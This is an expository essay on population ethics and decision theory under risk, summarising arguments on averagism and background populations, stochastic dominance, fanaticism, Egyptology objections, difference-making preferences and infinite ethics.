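- X: one person with welfare 0, who lives from time 1 to time 2
- Y: one person with welfare −1, who lives from time 2 to time 3

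At time 2, B chooses between two more options. Everyone B creates lives from time 2 to time 3.

- Z: three people with welfare 5
- W: one person with welfare 6

A counts everybody, because they all live after A's choice. By the time B chooses, the person in X has died, so B leaves that person out.

| What they choose | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| X and Z | 3.75 | 5 |
| X and W | 3 | 6 |
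| Y and Z | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Y and W | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If A chooses X, B will choose W, because an average of 6 is better than 5. If A chooses Y, the person at −1 will be alive in B's light cone, and B will choose Z, because adding three people at 5 raises the average more than adding one person at 6. A can foresee that choosing X will lead to an overall average of 3 and choosing Y to an average of 3.5, so A chooses Y.

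They end up with Y and Z, although both prefer X and Z. A has created a person with a life worse than nothing, instead of one with a neutral life, purely to influence B's decision.

The conflict disappears if both agents count everyone. If A chose X, B would choose Z because it gives an average of 3.75 rather than 3, so A would have no reason to choose Y. Total utilitarians would also choose X and Z, with or without the restriction, because B would prefer a total of 15 to a total of 6 whatever A had done.

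Tarsney and Thomas say that the argument essentially comes from Wlodzimierz Rabinowicz's 1989 paper *Act-Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas*. Thomas Hurka had described similar conflicts in 1982 for averagists who count only the future.

A and B could also be one person at two times. She might then avoid the problem through resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it even when her later self would prefer to deviate. Two people would need something like a binding promise. B has a reason to offer one, since X and Z together are better for B than Y and Z, but once A has chosen X, B's theory favours breaking the promise.

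How bad this conflict is depends on what one expects from a moral theory. It's no surprise when two egoists get in each other's way, because each wants something different. But A and B both care about everyone's welfare and disagree only because one of them acts later. Tarsney and Thomas leave readers to decide how much this counts against the restriction, but it seems a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to be impartial.

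### What a large background does to averagism

An averagist who rejects the restriction has to include everyone her choice doesn't affect. Tarsney and Thomas prove that if this background population is large enough, she will make nearly the same decisions as a critical-level utilitarian whose critical level is the background population's average welfare.

To see why, let Z be a background population with average welfare c, and let X be a group that one of the options would add to it. Write |X| and |Z| for the sizes of the two populations and X̄ for the average welfare in X. Adding X changes the overall average by

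$$\frac{|X|\,(\bar X-c)}{|X|+|Z|}$$

The numerator is the value a critical-level utilitarian with critical level c would give to X. The denominator is the size of the whole population. If Z is vastly larger than any group the agent could add, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the ranking depends on the numerator.

Suppose there are 10 billion people with welfare 1. One option would raise them all to 2. Another would leave them as they are and create 100 billion new people at 1.5. If nobody else exists, averagism favours the first option, since its average is 2 and the second's is about 1.45. Creating even more people at 1.5 wouldn't change this, because the average would stay below 1.5.

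If there is also a background population of about 4.3 billion individuals with average welfare 0, both options lead to an average of 1.4. If the background population is larger, creating the new people is better. With a background of 100 billion, for example, the average is 0.76 if the new people are created and 0.18 otherwise. A critical-level utilitarian with a critical level of 0 agrees, because the total is 160 billion if they are created and 20 billion otherwise.

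As the background grows, the two theories come to agree on which options are better and on how much better they are relative to one another. The size needed depends on the options, and a choice that affects trillions of people generally requires a much larger background than one that affects a village.

Other non-additive theories behave similarly when the background population is large. Variable value views, which resemble total utilitarianism for small populations and averagism for large ones, also come to agree with a critical-level theory. Some egalitarian theories subtract a penalty based on the average welfare gap between pairs of people. These approach a form of prioritarianism in which a benefit counts more if most of the background population is better off than the recipient.

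Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism leads to stranger results. It ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the person just below them. Suppose the background consists of a huge number of people at welfare 100. Under this theory, it is better to add two people at 99 than to add one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 ranks above the whole background and so has almost no weight.

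### How large is the background?

These results matter in practice only if the background is large compared with the groups that people's choices affect. Tarsney and Thomas estimate the number of past animals on Earth by multiplying the number alive at any time, the share that die each year and the number of years. For mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs, this gives

10¹¹ alive × 0.1 deaths per animal per year × 6.6 × 10⁷ years = 6.6 × 10¹⁷.

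They intend this as a lower bound. A death rate of 0.1 corresponds to a life expectancy of about ten years, and most wild animals die much younger, so the true number is probably higher.

| Population | Main assumptions | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alive today | | Under 10¹⁰ |
| All humans so far | | About 10¹¹ |
| Mammals in the last 66 million years | 10¹¹ alive at a time | At least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ |
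| Vertebrates in the last 500 million years | 10¹³ alive at a time | At least 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Future humans if they stay on Earth | 10¹⁰ alive at a time, each for a century, for a billion years | About 10¹⁷ |
| Future digital minds if civilisation spreads through space | Bostrom's estimate, counting 100 years of experience as one life | About 10⁵² |

Tarsney and Thomas argue that the background population would still be large if a mouse counted as less than one person, and that discounting the mouse may be unfair to it. If each mammal counts as a fiftieth of a person, a weight Shelly Kagan has suggested for mice, the mammal figure falls to about 10¹⁶. If each counts in proportion to its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons, the figure falls to about 10¹³, which is still a thousand times the number of people alive today. Even if only humans count, past humans outnumber living ones by more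 than ten to one.

Past animals are a large background population for a decision about people alive now, but they are far too few to be one for a decision about whether 10⁵² digital minds will ever exist. Only life elsewhere could be numerous enough. If civilisations arise independently in many places, at least 99% of them should be out of reach, because we can affect less than 1% of the universe. The combined population of those unreachable civilisations should be far larger than that of whatever descends from Earth. Tarsney and Thomas are much less confident in this argument than in their animal estimates, because nobody knows whether other civilisations exist.

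### Decisions that depend on unreachable lives

Tarsney and Thomas use the risk of an existential catastrophe, which they define as an event that drastically reduces the future population, to show how much the background matters. They suppose that 10¹⁰ people exist now, with average welfare 1, and that 10¹⁷ more will exist, with average welfare 2, unless a catastrophe happens. They also assume that the chance of a catastrophe is 50% and that the average welfare of the background is 0. They then calculate how much welfare the present generation should give up to reduce the risk slightly. The table applies their results to a reduction of one in a billion.

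| Theory | Size of the background | Share of present welfare worth giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 0.0000002% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average utilitarianism | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Critical-level utilitarianism with a critical level of 0 | Any size | 2% |

The sacrifice an averagist should accept is ten million times larger with the largest background than with none. A background of 10²⁰ could consist of the vertebrates that have lived on Earth, which scientists can study, or of 1,000 civilisations beyond the horizon, each with as many people as humanity's future would contain. In the second case, whether averagists should make large sacrifices for future generations would depend on whether those civilisations existed, which averagists could never find out.

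The average welfare of the background can matter even more than its size. Suppose the 1,000 civilisations have an average welfare of 3, and nothing changes for the present generation or its descendants. The future people, at welfare 2, would then lower the average, so averagists should want the catastrophe. By the same calculation, the present generation should be willing to give up about 1% of its welfare to raise the probability of catastrophe by one in a billion.

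Tarsney and Thomas discuss two possibilities for the background. If it consists mainly of small animals, its average welfare is probably close to zero, since most of them die young, and it may well be slightly negative. If it consists mainly of advanced civilisations, the average could be very high, very low or anything in between. Some evidence supports the first possibility, but if there are many civilisations, their members could easily outnumber all the animals that have ever lived on Earth.

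An averagist may also lose one of the main reasons for holding the view, which is that averagism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion in comparisons of entire populations. If a large background population has average welfare 0, adding enough people whose lives are barely worth living is better than adding fewer people with excellent lives. If the background average is positive, adding people in torment can be better than adding enough people whose lives are slightly good. Each additive theory that Tarsney and Thomas consider implies only one of the corresponding conclusions about entire populations, whereas averagism can lead to either result, depending on the background.

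Others could exploit this dependence. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an averagist, everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian, and the two galaxies can interact only by exchanging messages. The Andromedans could breed an astronomical number of small animals with bland lives and send proof to the Milky Way. The averagists would then have a huge background population with average welfare near 0 and would have to act like total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas don't think this is a strong reason to reject averagism, since almost any agent can be exploited in some way.

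The causal domain restriction would offer some protection here. Light takes about 2.5 million years to arrive from Andromeda, so by the time the proof came, the animals would be long dead and no one in the Milky Way could affect them. The Andromedans would have to keep breeding animals for millions more years to get around the restriction.

### A background within reach

Tarsney and Thomas also doubt that the restriction would make the background population small. An agent's future light cone contains many individuals whose lives she could affect in principle but whose welfare would be much the same whichever of her actual options she chose. At least 10¹² wild mammals and 10¹⁴ vertebrates will live in the next hundred years, and most human decisions will hardly change their welfare.

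A decision may still change which animals are born, since small disturbances affect when animals mate. But under averagism, only the number of individuals at each level of welfare matters. If one option leads to a mouse with welfare 1 and another leads to a different mouse with welfare 1, one mouse with welfare 1 belongs to the background.

The same is true of most people. Suppose a donor can spend $1 million on either malaria nets or reducing the risk of human extinction. Even the nets would change the welfare of only a tiny fraction of the people alive in the next few decades, so the donor can treat nearly everyone else as background. A restricted averagist may therefore still behave much like a critical-level utilitarian, with a critical level close to the average welfare of the animals and people who will live whatever she does.

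This is a good reply to someone who adopts the restriction so that large numbers of future people don't dominate her decisions. It is a weaker reply to someone who only wants to ignore causally isolated events, since the restriction still excludes those events.

But even she would have to consider many events she will never observe, because travellers to many of the galaxies she can affect could never send a message back. Anyone who lives in these galaxies in the distant future will count towards her average, although she will almost certainly do nothing to help or harm them.

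The agent could narrow the domain to individuals whose welfare differs between her options. This would remove the whole background, but it would make her ranking of two options depend on what else she could do. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child, who would have welfare 5, and their decision affects nobody else. If they don't have the child, the domain is empty and has no average.

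Now suppose the couple could instead help a neighbour, raising his welfare from 6 to 7. Because one of their options changes his welfare, he is included in the average. Having the child now gives an average of 5.5 and doing nothing gives 6, so having the child is worse. The couple now have a reason against having the child just because they could help the neighbour, even if they don't intend to.

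## Does uncertainty about isolated events change which risks to take?

Under an additive axiology, the value of isolated events cancels out when an agent compares two outcomes. But agents usually don't know which outcome an option will lead to, so they have to compare risks. Whether the value of isolated events still cancels out then depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

Imagine a total utilitarian who can either save four lives for certain or toss a coin and save nine if it lands heads. If she is risk-neutral, she compares the expected values, 4 and 4.5, and tosses the coin. The rest of the world adds the same amount to both, so she can ignore it.

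If she is risk-averse, she might instead maximise the expected square root of the world's total value. If the rest of the world is worth 0, this expected value is √4 = 2 for saving the four and ½√0 + ½√9 = 1.5 for tossing the coin, so she saves the four. If it is worth 100, the expected values are √104 ≈ 10.20 and ½√100 + ½√109 ≈ 10.22, so she tosses the coin.

Not all risk-averse agents have this problem. Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, describes one whose utility is −2⁻ⁿ when the world's total value is n. Adding b units of value to every outcome multiplies each option's expected utility by 2⁻ᵇ, which leaves the ranking unchanged. This agent can therefore ignore isolated events if she knows how much value they contain. If she doesn't know, she may have the problem too, because of a very weak principle about risk.

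### Stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. *Exceeding Expectations*, by Christian Tarsney, illustrates this with two tickets for a coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails and nothing otherwise.

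| Payoff | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| At least $0 | 100% | 100% |
| At least $1 | 50% | 50% |
| At least $2 | 0% | 50% |

The Tails ticket dominates, although its holder will wish she had the Heads ticket if the coin lands heads. Choosing the Heads ticket is hard to justify, because whatever payoff someone hopes for, the Tails ticket is at least as likely to provide it. Tarsney knows of no widely discussed theory of how people should choose that permits dominated options.

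The principle seems too weak to settle most real choices. Suppose an agent can either do nothing or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. Neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely to save two lives, while doing nothing is more likely to avoid causing a death. The principle therefore allows a cautious agent to do nothing and a bold one to gamble.

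### How background uncertainty creates dominance

This changes if the agent cares about the world's total value and doesn't know how much value the background contains. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty, and defines it so that neither the agent's choice nor its outcome provides any evidence about the background.

Suppose we measure value in lives saved, and the agent is 95% confident that the background is worth between −30 and 30, with her probabilities falling off exponentially on either side of 0. The table shows how likely the whole world is to reach various levels of value.

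| Total value of the world | If she does nothing | If she takes the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| At least −20 | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| At least −10 | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| At least 0 | 50.0% | 52.2% |
| At least 10 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| At least 20 | 6.8% | 7.2% |

The gamble gives a better chance than doing nothing of reaching every level, including those the table leaves out. It therefore stochastically dominates doing nothing, and the agent should take it however risk-averse she is.

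For any level x, the gamble raises the world's value to at least x if it succeeds and the background is worth between x − 2 and x. It lowers the world's value below x if it fails and the background is worth between x and x + 1. Success and failure are equally likely, but the first interval is twice as wide as the second. The gamble therefore makes reaching x more likely unless the background's probability density is, on average, at least twice as high in the second interval.

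If the distribution has exponential or heavier tails, its density changes by at most a fixed factor over any given distance, and that factor shrinks as the distribution spreads out. If it is a bell curve, the factor grows without limit far from the centre, so the gamble makes some extremely bad totals more likely and doesn't dominate.

Tarsney proves a general condition. Let Δ(x) be the first option's chance of yielding at least x minus the second option's, with the background left out. Let β be the background's density and R the difference between the best and worst possible payoffs. The first option dominates if

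$$\frac{\int \Delta^{+}(x)\,dx}{\int \Delta^{-}(x)\,dx}\;>\;\max_{x,\;|y|\le R}\frac{\beta(x+y)}{\beta(x)}$$

where Δ⁺ is the part of Δ above zero and Δ⁻ the size of the part below. The left side is greater than 1 whenever the first option has the higher expected value. For the gamble above it is 2. The right side is about 1.35 in the example, and it approaches 1 as the background becomes more uncertain. With enough heavy-tailed background uncertainty, then, the option with the higher expected value always comes to dominate.

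*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) independently reached a similar result. *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020) adds that when comparing two gambles, a higher expected value guarantees dominance only with heavy tails on both sides. A heavy left tail alone is not enough.

### Tiny probabilities

Tarsney proposes that rationality requires an agent only to reject stochastically dominated options. Under realistic background uncertainty, this rule closely matches expected value theory in ordinary gambles but permits more choices in extreme ones.

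He illustrates this with an agent who is 95% confident that the background is worth between −500 and 500 lives. One gamble has a 50% chance of causing a death and a probability p of saving two lives. Its expected value is positive if p is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 25.2%. If the gamble could save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value is positive when p is above 0.025%, but it dominates doing nothing only when p is above about 0.3%, twelve times as high.

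An agent might have to choose between saving one life for certain and taking a small chance of saving a vast number. For the long shot to dominate, its probability must be at least roughly one divided by the width of the range in which the agent is 50% confident the background value lies. Increasing the number of lives at stake hardly lowers this threshold. Tarsney thinks the range should be at least a billion lives wide. If so, an agent may save the one life rather than take a 10⁻³⁰ chance of creating 10⁵² lives, even though that chance has an expected value of 10²² lives.

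He gives several reasons to think that background uncertainty is this large. Nobody knows an upper limit on the size of the universe. If the universe is finite, one prior from cosmology makes the probability density of its volume V proportional to V^(−5/3), which has a much heavier tail than an exponential distribution. Even an agent who doubts this prior should probably give it some weight, and a mixture of distributions has tails as heavy as those of its heaviest-tailed component.

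The assumption that the value of an agent's act is independent of the value of isolated events may be harder to defend. If a donor doesn't know whether fish can suffer, the answer affects both how much good she does by helping fish and how much suffering there is among similar animals in distant galaxies. Tarsney's theorems don't cover this kind of shared uncertainty.

Where they do apply, isolated events affect what an agent is required to do. Someone who knows almost exactly how much value those events contain can be permitted to refuse a gamble that a less certain person, with the same values and options, must accept.

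### The Egyptology argument for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that, for any guaranteed finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger good that is better to have at that probability. Risk-neutral total utilitarians are committed to it. Russell cites Nick Bostrom's estimate of the value of humanity's future, which implies that reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million million million million is better than saving 100,000 people, even though the reduction will almost certainly make no difference.

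Anyone who wants to deny fanaticism has to answer a continuum argument from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. An agent can save a million people for certain. Someone offers her a 99% chance of saving vastly more instead, then a 98% chance of saving vastly more again, and so on down to 1%. With finer steps, the sequence can end at any probability above zero. Each swap looks like an improvement. If each one is, and if "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving a million people for certain. To deny fanaticism, she has to refuse at least one swap, however large the prize.

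Suppose she refuses to exchange a 50% chance of saving a million people for a 49% chance of saving N people, however large N is. Wilkinson uses this kind of refusal to create a problem involving ancient Egypt. X and Y are options available today, and B is what might have happened on the banks of the Nile thousands of years ago. The columns are possible states of the world, and X⊕B combines X and B in each state.

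| | Probability 49% | Probability 1% | Probability 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | N | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 million | 0 |
| B | 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| X⊕B | N + 1 million | 0 | 0 |
| Y⊕B | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |

Considered by themselves, X is clearly better than Y, because it has a much higher chance of saving many more people and stochastically dominates Y. With the Egyptian event included, she chooses between a 49% chance of N + 1 million and a 50% chance of a million, which is the swap she refuses. Whether X is better today therefore depends on an event in ancient Egypt that neither X nor Y affects. Anyone who denies fanaticism must accept this kind of dependence somewhere in the sequence.

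She violates Separability for Options, the principle that, for any options X, Y and Z, X is at least as good as Y if and only if X⊕Z is at least as good as Y⊕Z. It extends Separability for Outcomes, the principle behind the original Egyptology objection, to risky options. Together with stochastic dominance and transitivity, it implies fanaticism.

### Russell's counterargument

Russell shows that full separability conflicts with stochastic dominance. His argument draws on a 2009 paper by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, which Zachary Goodsell later applied to population ethics. Wilkinson gives a simpler version that uses the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game pays 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on.

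In option H, the agent plays the game if another coin lands heads and gets nothing if it lands tails. Option T is the same with heads and tails reversed. Every payoff is as likely under H as under T, so the two options are equally good.

Now suppose an isolated galaxy receives whatever H pays, and the same tosses decide the result in both places. If the agent chooses H, both places receive a payout if the first coin lands heads, and neither does if it lands tails. If she chooses T, exactly one place receives a payout either way.

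| Total value | Probability under H⊕H | Probability under T⊕H |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

The pattern continues forever. The columns differ only in the first two rows, where T⊕H has a 1/2 chance of 2 and H⊕H has a 1/2 chance of 0. So T⊕H stochastically dominates H⊕H, and adding H to two equally good options has made one better than the other.

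In Russell's own version, one lottery is slightly better than each of two others. But two copies of the better lottery have the same total in every state as the other two lotteries together. Separability then implies that the two copies are better than themselves.

The contradiction depends only on values adding up and having no upper limit, not on fanaticism. So the first form of the Egyptology argument relies on premises that can't all be true. Beckstead and Thomas had suggested that modest violations of separability might be acceptable, but that avoiding fanaticism requires dramatic ones. Russell replies that once isolated events matter in some cases, we should trust our intuitions less in the others.

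A theory can keep both separability and stochastic dominance by limiting how much value each region can contain. In one of Russell's models, the world's utility is the sum of the utilities of its near and far parts, each of which has an upper bound. The agent can then ignore the far part without being a fanatic, because no prize is large enough to justify a gamble with a sufficiently small chance of winning it. But when a galaxy is close to its limit, no improvement there could make up for a large loss here, even if it created trillions of happy lives. With some further assumptions, Russell proves that anyone who accepts full separability and stochastic dominance must reject fanaticism, so the intuition about Egypt can also support an argument against fanaticism.

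Russell also considers limiting separability to options with finitely many possible outcomes. This version is consistent and still supports fanaticism, but it is unclear why it should be true if the general principle is false. Wilkinson adds that it would still allow a choice today to depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St Petersburg game. Even someone sure that the value of everything in ancient Egypt was between 0 and 1,000 would have infinitely many possible values to consider, so the limited principle wouldn't apply.

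### A principle for independent options

Wilkinson proposes a different restriction, Separability for Independent Options. It applies only when the value of Z is probabilistically independent of both X and Y, and it then requires their ranking to stay the same when Z is added. H is not independent of itself, so the principle doesn't apply to Russell's case. It doesn't apply to the first Egyptology argument either, since the event in Egypt happened in exactly the states where X succeeds.

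Tarsney's result makes a new Egyptology argument possible. Suppose one option saves one life for certain and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 8,000. The value of what happened in Egypt, B, is independent of both options. Its distribution has exponential tails, with a 95% chance that B is between about −3,000 and 3,000. Once B is added to each option, the gamble stochastically dominates the sure thing and is therefore better. By Separability for Independent Options, the gamble must also be better without B. The same argument works for any smaller probability if the prize is large enough and B is spread widely enough, so fanaticism follows.

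If X has a higher finite expected value than Y, some spread-out enough B will make X⊕B stochastically dominate Y⊕B. Separability for Independent Options then lets us remove B and conclude that X is better. Together, stochastic dominance and this principle therefore imply almost everything that expected value theory does. They don't always imply that two options with the same expected value are equally good, because often no B makes X⊕B and Y⊕B each at least as good as the other.

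Tarsney reaches a more permissive conclusion from the same mathematics because he considers only the background uncertainty an agent actually has. Given what the agent knows about the universe, a 10⁻³⁰ chance may not dominate a sure thing. Wilkinson can use any possible background B, including one far more uncertain than the real one, because the principle keeps the ranking the same with any independent B or none.

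### Why stop at independent options?

Wilkinson needs a reason to accept the restricted principle that doesn't also support the full one. He rejects two candidates.

The first argument appeals to attitudes to risk. Suppose H* pays 1 if a coin lands heads and T* pays 1 if it lands tails. Adding H* to H* gives 2 or nothing, while adding H* to T* gives 1 for certain. It is natural to care whether a bet is doubled or hedged, a difference that arises only when options are correlated. But the restricted principle leads to risk neutrality, so anyone who accepts it has to dismiss nearly all such concerns. Making an exception for St Petersburg games alone would be arbitrary.

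The second is the Sure Thing Principle. If X would be at least as good as Y given each possible answer to some question, such as who will win the next election, then X is at least as good as Y now. Applying this principle to the question of how Z turns out supports separability for independent options.

But if the question can have infinitely many answers, the Sure Thing Principle conflicts with fanaticism and stochastic dominance. Fanaticism implies that some version of the St Petersburg game is better than any of its own possible payoffs, which are all finite. If two such games are independent, then whatever the first one pays, playing the second is better than that payoff. The Sure Thing Principle then implies that the second game is better than the first. But the two games have the same chance of every payoff, so stochastic dominance implies that they are equally good.

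Wilkinson therefore defends a weaker rule, the "Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle". It applies only if, whatever the agent might learn, she would be comparing the same two options with a constant added to every payoff. If Egypt was worth 500, she compares X + 500 with Y + 500, and if it was worth −200, she compares X − 200 with Y − 200. The rule doesn't apply to the two St Petersburg games, because each payoff of the first game leaves a different comparison. Wilkinson thinks shifts don't matter because differences in value are more fundamental than absolute amounts.

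He also has a more modest reason for preferring the restricted principle. We want to ignore Egypt in as many decisions as possible, but stochastic dominance and transitivity are even more plausible than separability, and the restricted principle appears compatible with both.

The agent who maximises the expected square root of total value won't accept the new rule, since adding the same amount of value to every outcome can change her choice. But she also has to accept that known facts about ancient Egypt can matter to her choices. The argument is stronger against someone who agrees that known amounts of isolated value don't matter but thinks that unknown amounts do.

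### What if the agent could find out?

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) illustrates this inconsistency with the ancient Indus Valley, about which we know even less than about Egypt. An agent who denies fanaticism and ignores known amounts of background value would prefer a safe option to a risky one, whatever she learned about the Indus Valley. But while she remains ignorant, her uncertainty may make the risky option stochastically dominate the safe one. She then has to judge the risky option better, even though she knows that years of research would bring her back to the safe one.

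Russell replies that the fanatic has the same problem. It rests on the assumption that if X would not be better than Y whatever one learned, X is not better now. He shows that this assumption, together with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. Of the two St Petersburg games, the second dominates the first if its payoffs are slightly higher. But whatever the second game turns out to pay, the fanatic would then rather have the unplayed first game, so she can predict how she will change her mind.

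So a fanatic can hardly use this as a decisive objection to her opponents. The new version of the Egyptology argument is safer here, because its rule applies only to shifted copies of the same comparison.

Russell's agent with utility −2⁻ⁿ avoids fanaticism about gains but not about losses. Her utility never rises above 0, so she won't give up a large sure good for a tiny chance of a prize, however great. But to keep ignoring known background value when lives can also be bad, she has to use the same formula for negative n, where her utility falls without limit. She will therefore accept a certain, serious loss to avoid an arbitrarily small risk of a much worse one. Russell proves more generally that anyone who ignores known background value must be a fanatic about gains, losses or both, if they also accept a version of the Sure Thing Principle for finitely many answers and some assumptions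 about which outcomes are possible and comparable.

Both fanaticism and its rejection have other problems. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that rejecting all fanatical trades conflicts with three plausible principles: that "better than" is never circular, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. One objection to fanaticism that Kosonen lists in *Expected Value Fanaticism* is vulnerability to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off. For example, someone who thinks a St Petersburg game is better than any of its payoffs will pay to exchange whatever she wins for another game, and then pay again. Russell isn't persuaded by either of the arguments for fanaticism he examines, but he doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

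### Judging options by the difference the agent makes

An agent could try to avoid all this by subtracting the background before she considers risk. For each possible state of the world, she would calculate how much better the outcome would be if she acted than if she did nothing, and then apply her risk aversion to those differences. Her uncertainty about distant galaxies would no longer affect her choice.

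A commenter on *Introduction to expected value fanaticism* favours a similar method, which cancels whatever the options have in common and then applies a bounded function to the remaining differences. The commenter admits that this violates stochastic dominance and may seem ad hoc, but gives it some weight because it fits other intuitions well.

The method also fits the isolation argument's first premise, because it considers only the differences between options. With an additive axiology and no uncertainty, it gives the same ranking as comparing total values. Under uncertainty, the two methods can rank options differently if the agent is risk-averse.

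Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, examine whether someone who wants to make a difference really wants the world to be better. They first set aside the desire to be the direct cause of something good. For example, Jacinta and Abdullah both see a child drowning, and only one of them can attempt the rescue. Abdullah would do a better job, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who saves the child. She would avoid this mistake if she compared outcomes, since the child would be better off if she let Abdullah go.

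Even the outcome-comparison version can lead to strange hopes. Suppose Jon is about to help after a landslide but doesn't know how severe it was. If it was mild, he will save two people and one will die. If it was severe, he will save six and fourteen will die. If he always prefers to make a bigger difference, he will hope it was severe. This hope does no harm, because he can't control the landslide and should help either way.

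Risk aversion about the difference one makes can lead to worse choices. Greaves and colleagues object that it violates stochastic dominance. Suppose a storm will hit one of two villages, with equal probability. The only flood barrier is at the northern village, where it would save ten people if the storm hit. An engineer can move it to the southern village, where it would save eleven. Moving it dominates leaving it, because a 50% chance of saving eleven people is better than a 50% chance of saving ten. But compared with doing nothing, moving it will lead to either eleven fewer deaths or ten more. If the engineer is averse enough to risk in the difference she makes, she will leave the barrier where it is.

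The other main objection is that agents with these preferences can collectively defeat their own purpose. Suppose two donors can each either save four people for certain or fund a different experimental vaccine, which will save ten if it works. Exactly one of the two vaccines works, but nobody knows which. If both donors are risk-averse about the difference they make, each may choose to save the four, for a total of eight, even though funding both vaccines would save ten for certain. A donor who was risk-averse about the total would see that funding the second vaccine removes the risk of funding the first. But a donor who is risk-averse about her own difference subtracts the other donor's contribution before she considers risk.

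Greaves and colleagues think this way of reasoning is common among people who want to do good. Many donors spread their money over several charities, or support poverty relief over reducing the risk of human extinction, even when they expect the alternative to do more good. They often say they want to avoid risk, but that explains their choices only if they mean the risk of achieving nothing themselves, rather than the risk that the world goes badly.

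The method also needs a definition of "doing nothing". The agent could instead compare each pair of options directly, but if it is risk-averse, it can then rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

Greaves and colleagues conclude that preferences for making a difference are not purely benevolent, but not that they are wrong. They leave open whether someone could justify these preferences as part of a meaningful life. Their objections about risk don't apply to an agent who maximises the expected difference she makes. She never has to calculate the expected value of isolated events, so she can ignore them even if that value is undefined. It may be undefined if the tails are as heavy as those of the prior for the size of the universe. But if the value she can add has no upper limit, she is a fanatic, who would give up any certain gain for even a tiny chance of a large enough one.

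## What if the part of the world beyond our reach is infinite?

In the isolation argument, the value of the isolated part of the world, b, cancels out of a subtraction such as (10 + b) − (7 + b). This works only if b is finite. If b is infinite, both totals are infinite, and subtracting one from the other gives no definite answer.

The universe may well be infinite. Inflation, an influential but disputed theory of how the universe expanded in its first moments, implies that it is. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2022) adds that such a universe would almost certainly contain infinitely many near-perfect copies of anything that happens here.

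### Infinitarian paralysis

In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed amount ε above zero, it contains infinitely many things worth at least ε each and infinitely many worth −ε or less. The things might be lives, experiences or whole societies. The good and the bad in such a world each add up to infinity. The fixed amount ensures this, because infinitely many values can have a finite sum if they shrink fast enough, as in ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

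In the usual arithmetic of infinite quantities, adding or subtracting a finite amount does not change an infinite total. Saving a village and burning it down both leave the total good and the total bad infinite. The net value, ∞ − ∞, is undefined in both cases. So if the right act is the one that leads to the greatest total value, no act is better than any other. Bostrom calls this infinitarian paralysis. He thinks we must reject any theory that implies it, because under such a theory it would make no moral difference whether we caused another Holocaust or prevented one.

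In a canonically infinite world, the Holocaust adds nothing to the total amount of suffering. This wouldn't be true if the universe were huge but finite. If a hundred thousand other planets had holocausts of their own, the one on Earth would be a tiny fraction of all the suffering there has been, but it would still have added millions of destroyed lives to the total.

Averaging doesn't help, since a finite gain spread over infinitely many people leaves the average unchanged. The online essay *On infinite ethics* calls infinite ethics "everyone's problem" because prioritarians face the same difficulty, as do people who believe in rights and special obligations but also give some weight to total welfare.

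The problem arises even if the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that the world is infinite. The expected value of each of her options then includes 1% of an undefined quantity, so it is undefined too. In Pascal's wager, where any chance of an eternity in heaven is supposed to outweigh every earthly sacrifice, she could reply that she doesn't want heaven infinitely much. Bostrom points out that someone who adds up everyone's welfare can't reply this way, because she is committed to the view that infinitely many good lives are infinitely good.

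An agent in a finite world may ignore isolated events because they make no difference to her choice. If the world is infinite, it seems she has to ignore them, because otherwise she has no reason to do anything.

### Bostrom's causal approach

An agent can ignore causally isolated events by maximising the expected value of what she causes instead of the expected value of the world. Bostrom calls this the causal approach. He imagines an endless line of people whose welfare alternates between 1 and −1. An agent can raise one person's welfare from 1 to 2. Total welfare is undefined whatever she does, but her act causes a gain of 1, so on this approach she should do it.

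One could also try to shrink the infinite part by discounting value by its distance from the agent. Bostrom rejects this, citing Parfit's remark that nobody thinks it is justified to care less about the effects of our acts at some rate per yard. Discounting also wouldn't always work, because the amount of value might grow with distance faster than the discount reduces it. The causal approach instead gives full weight to every effect, however far away.

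Bostrom prefers the causal approach but has several objections to it. The first is that, under it, the agent should help the person in the line even though helping doesn't make the world any better. This is awkward for consequentialists, who usually say we should help people because it improves the world. Bostrom allows that we might be willing to accept this problem. It is milder than the one averagists face in finite worlds, where an agent that considers only the part it can affect may make the whole world worse.

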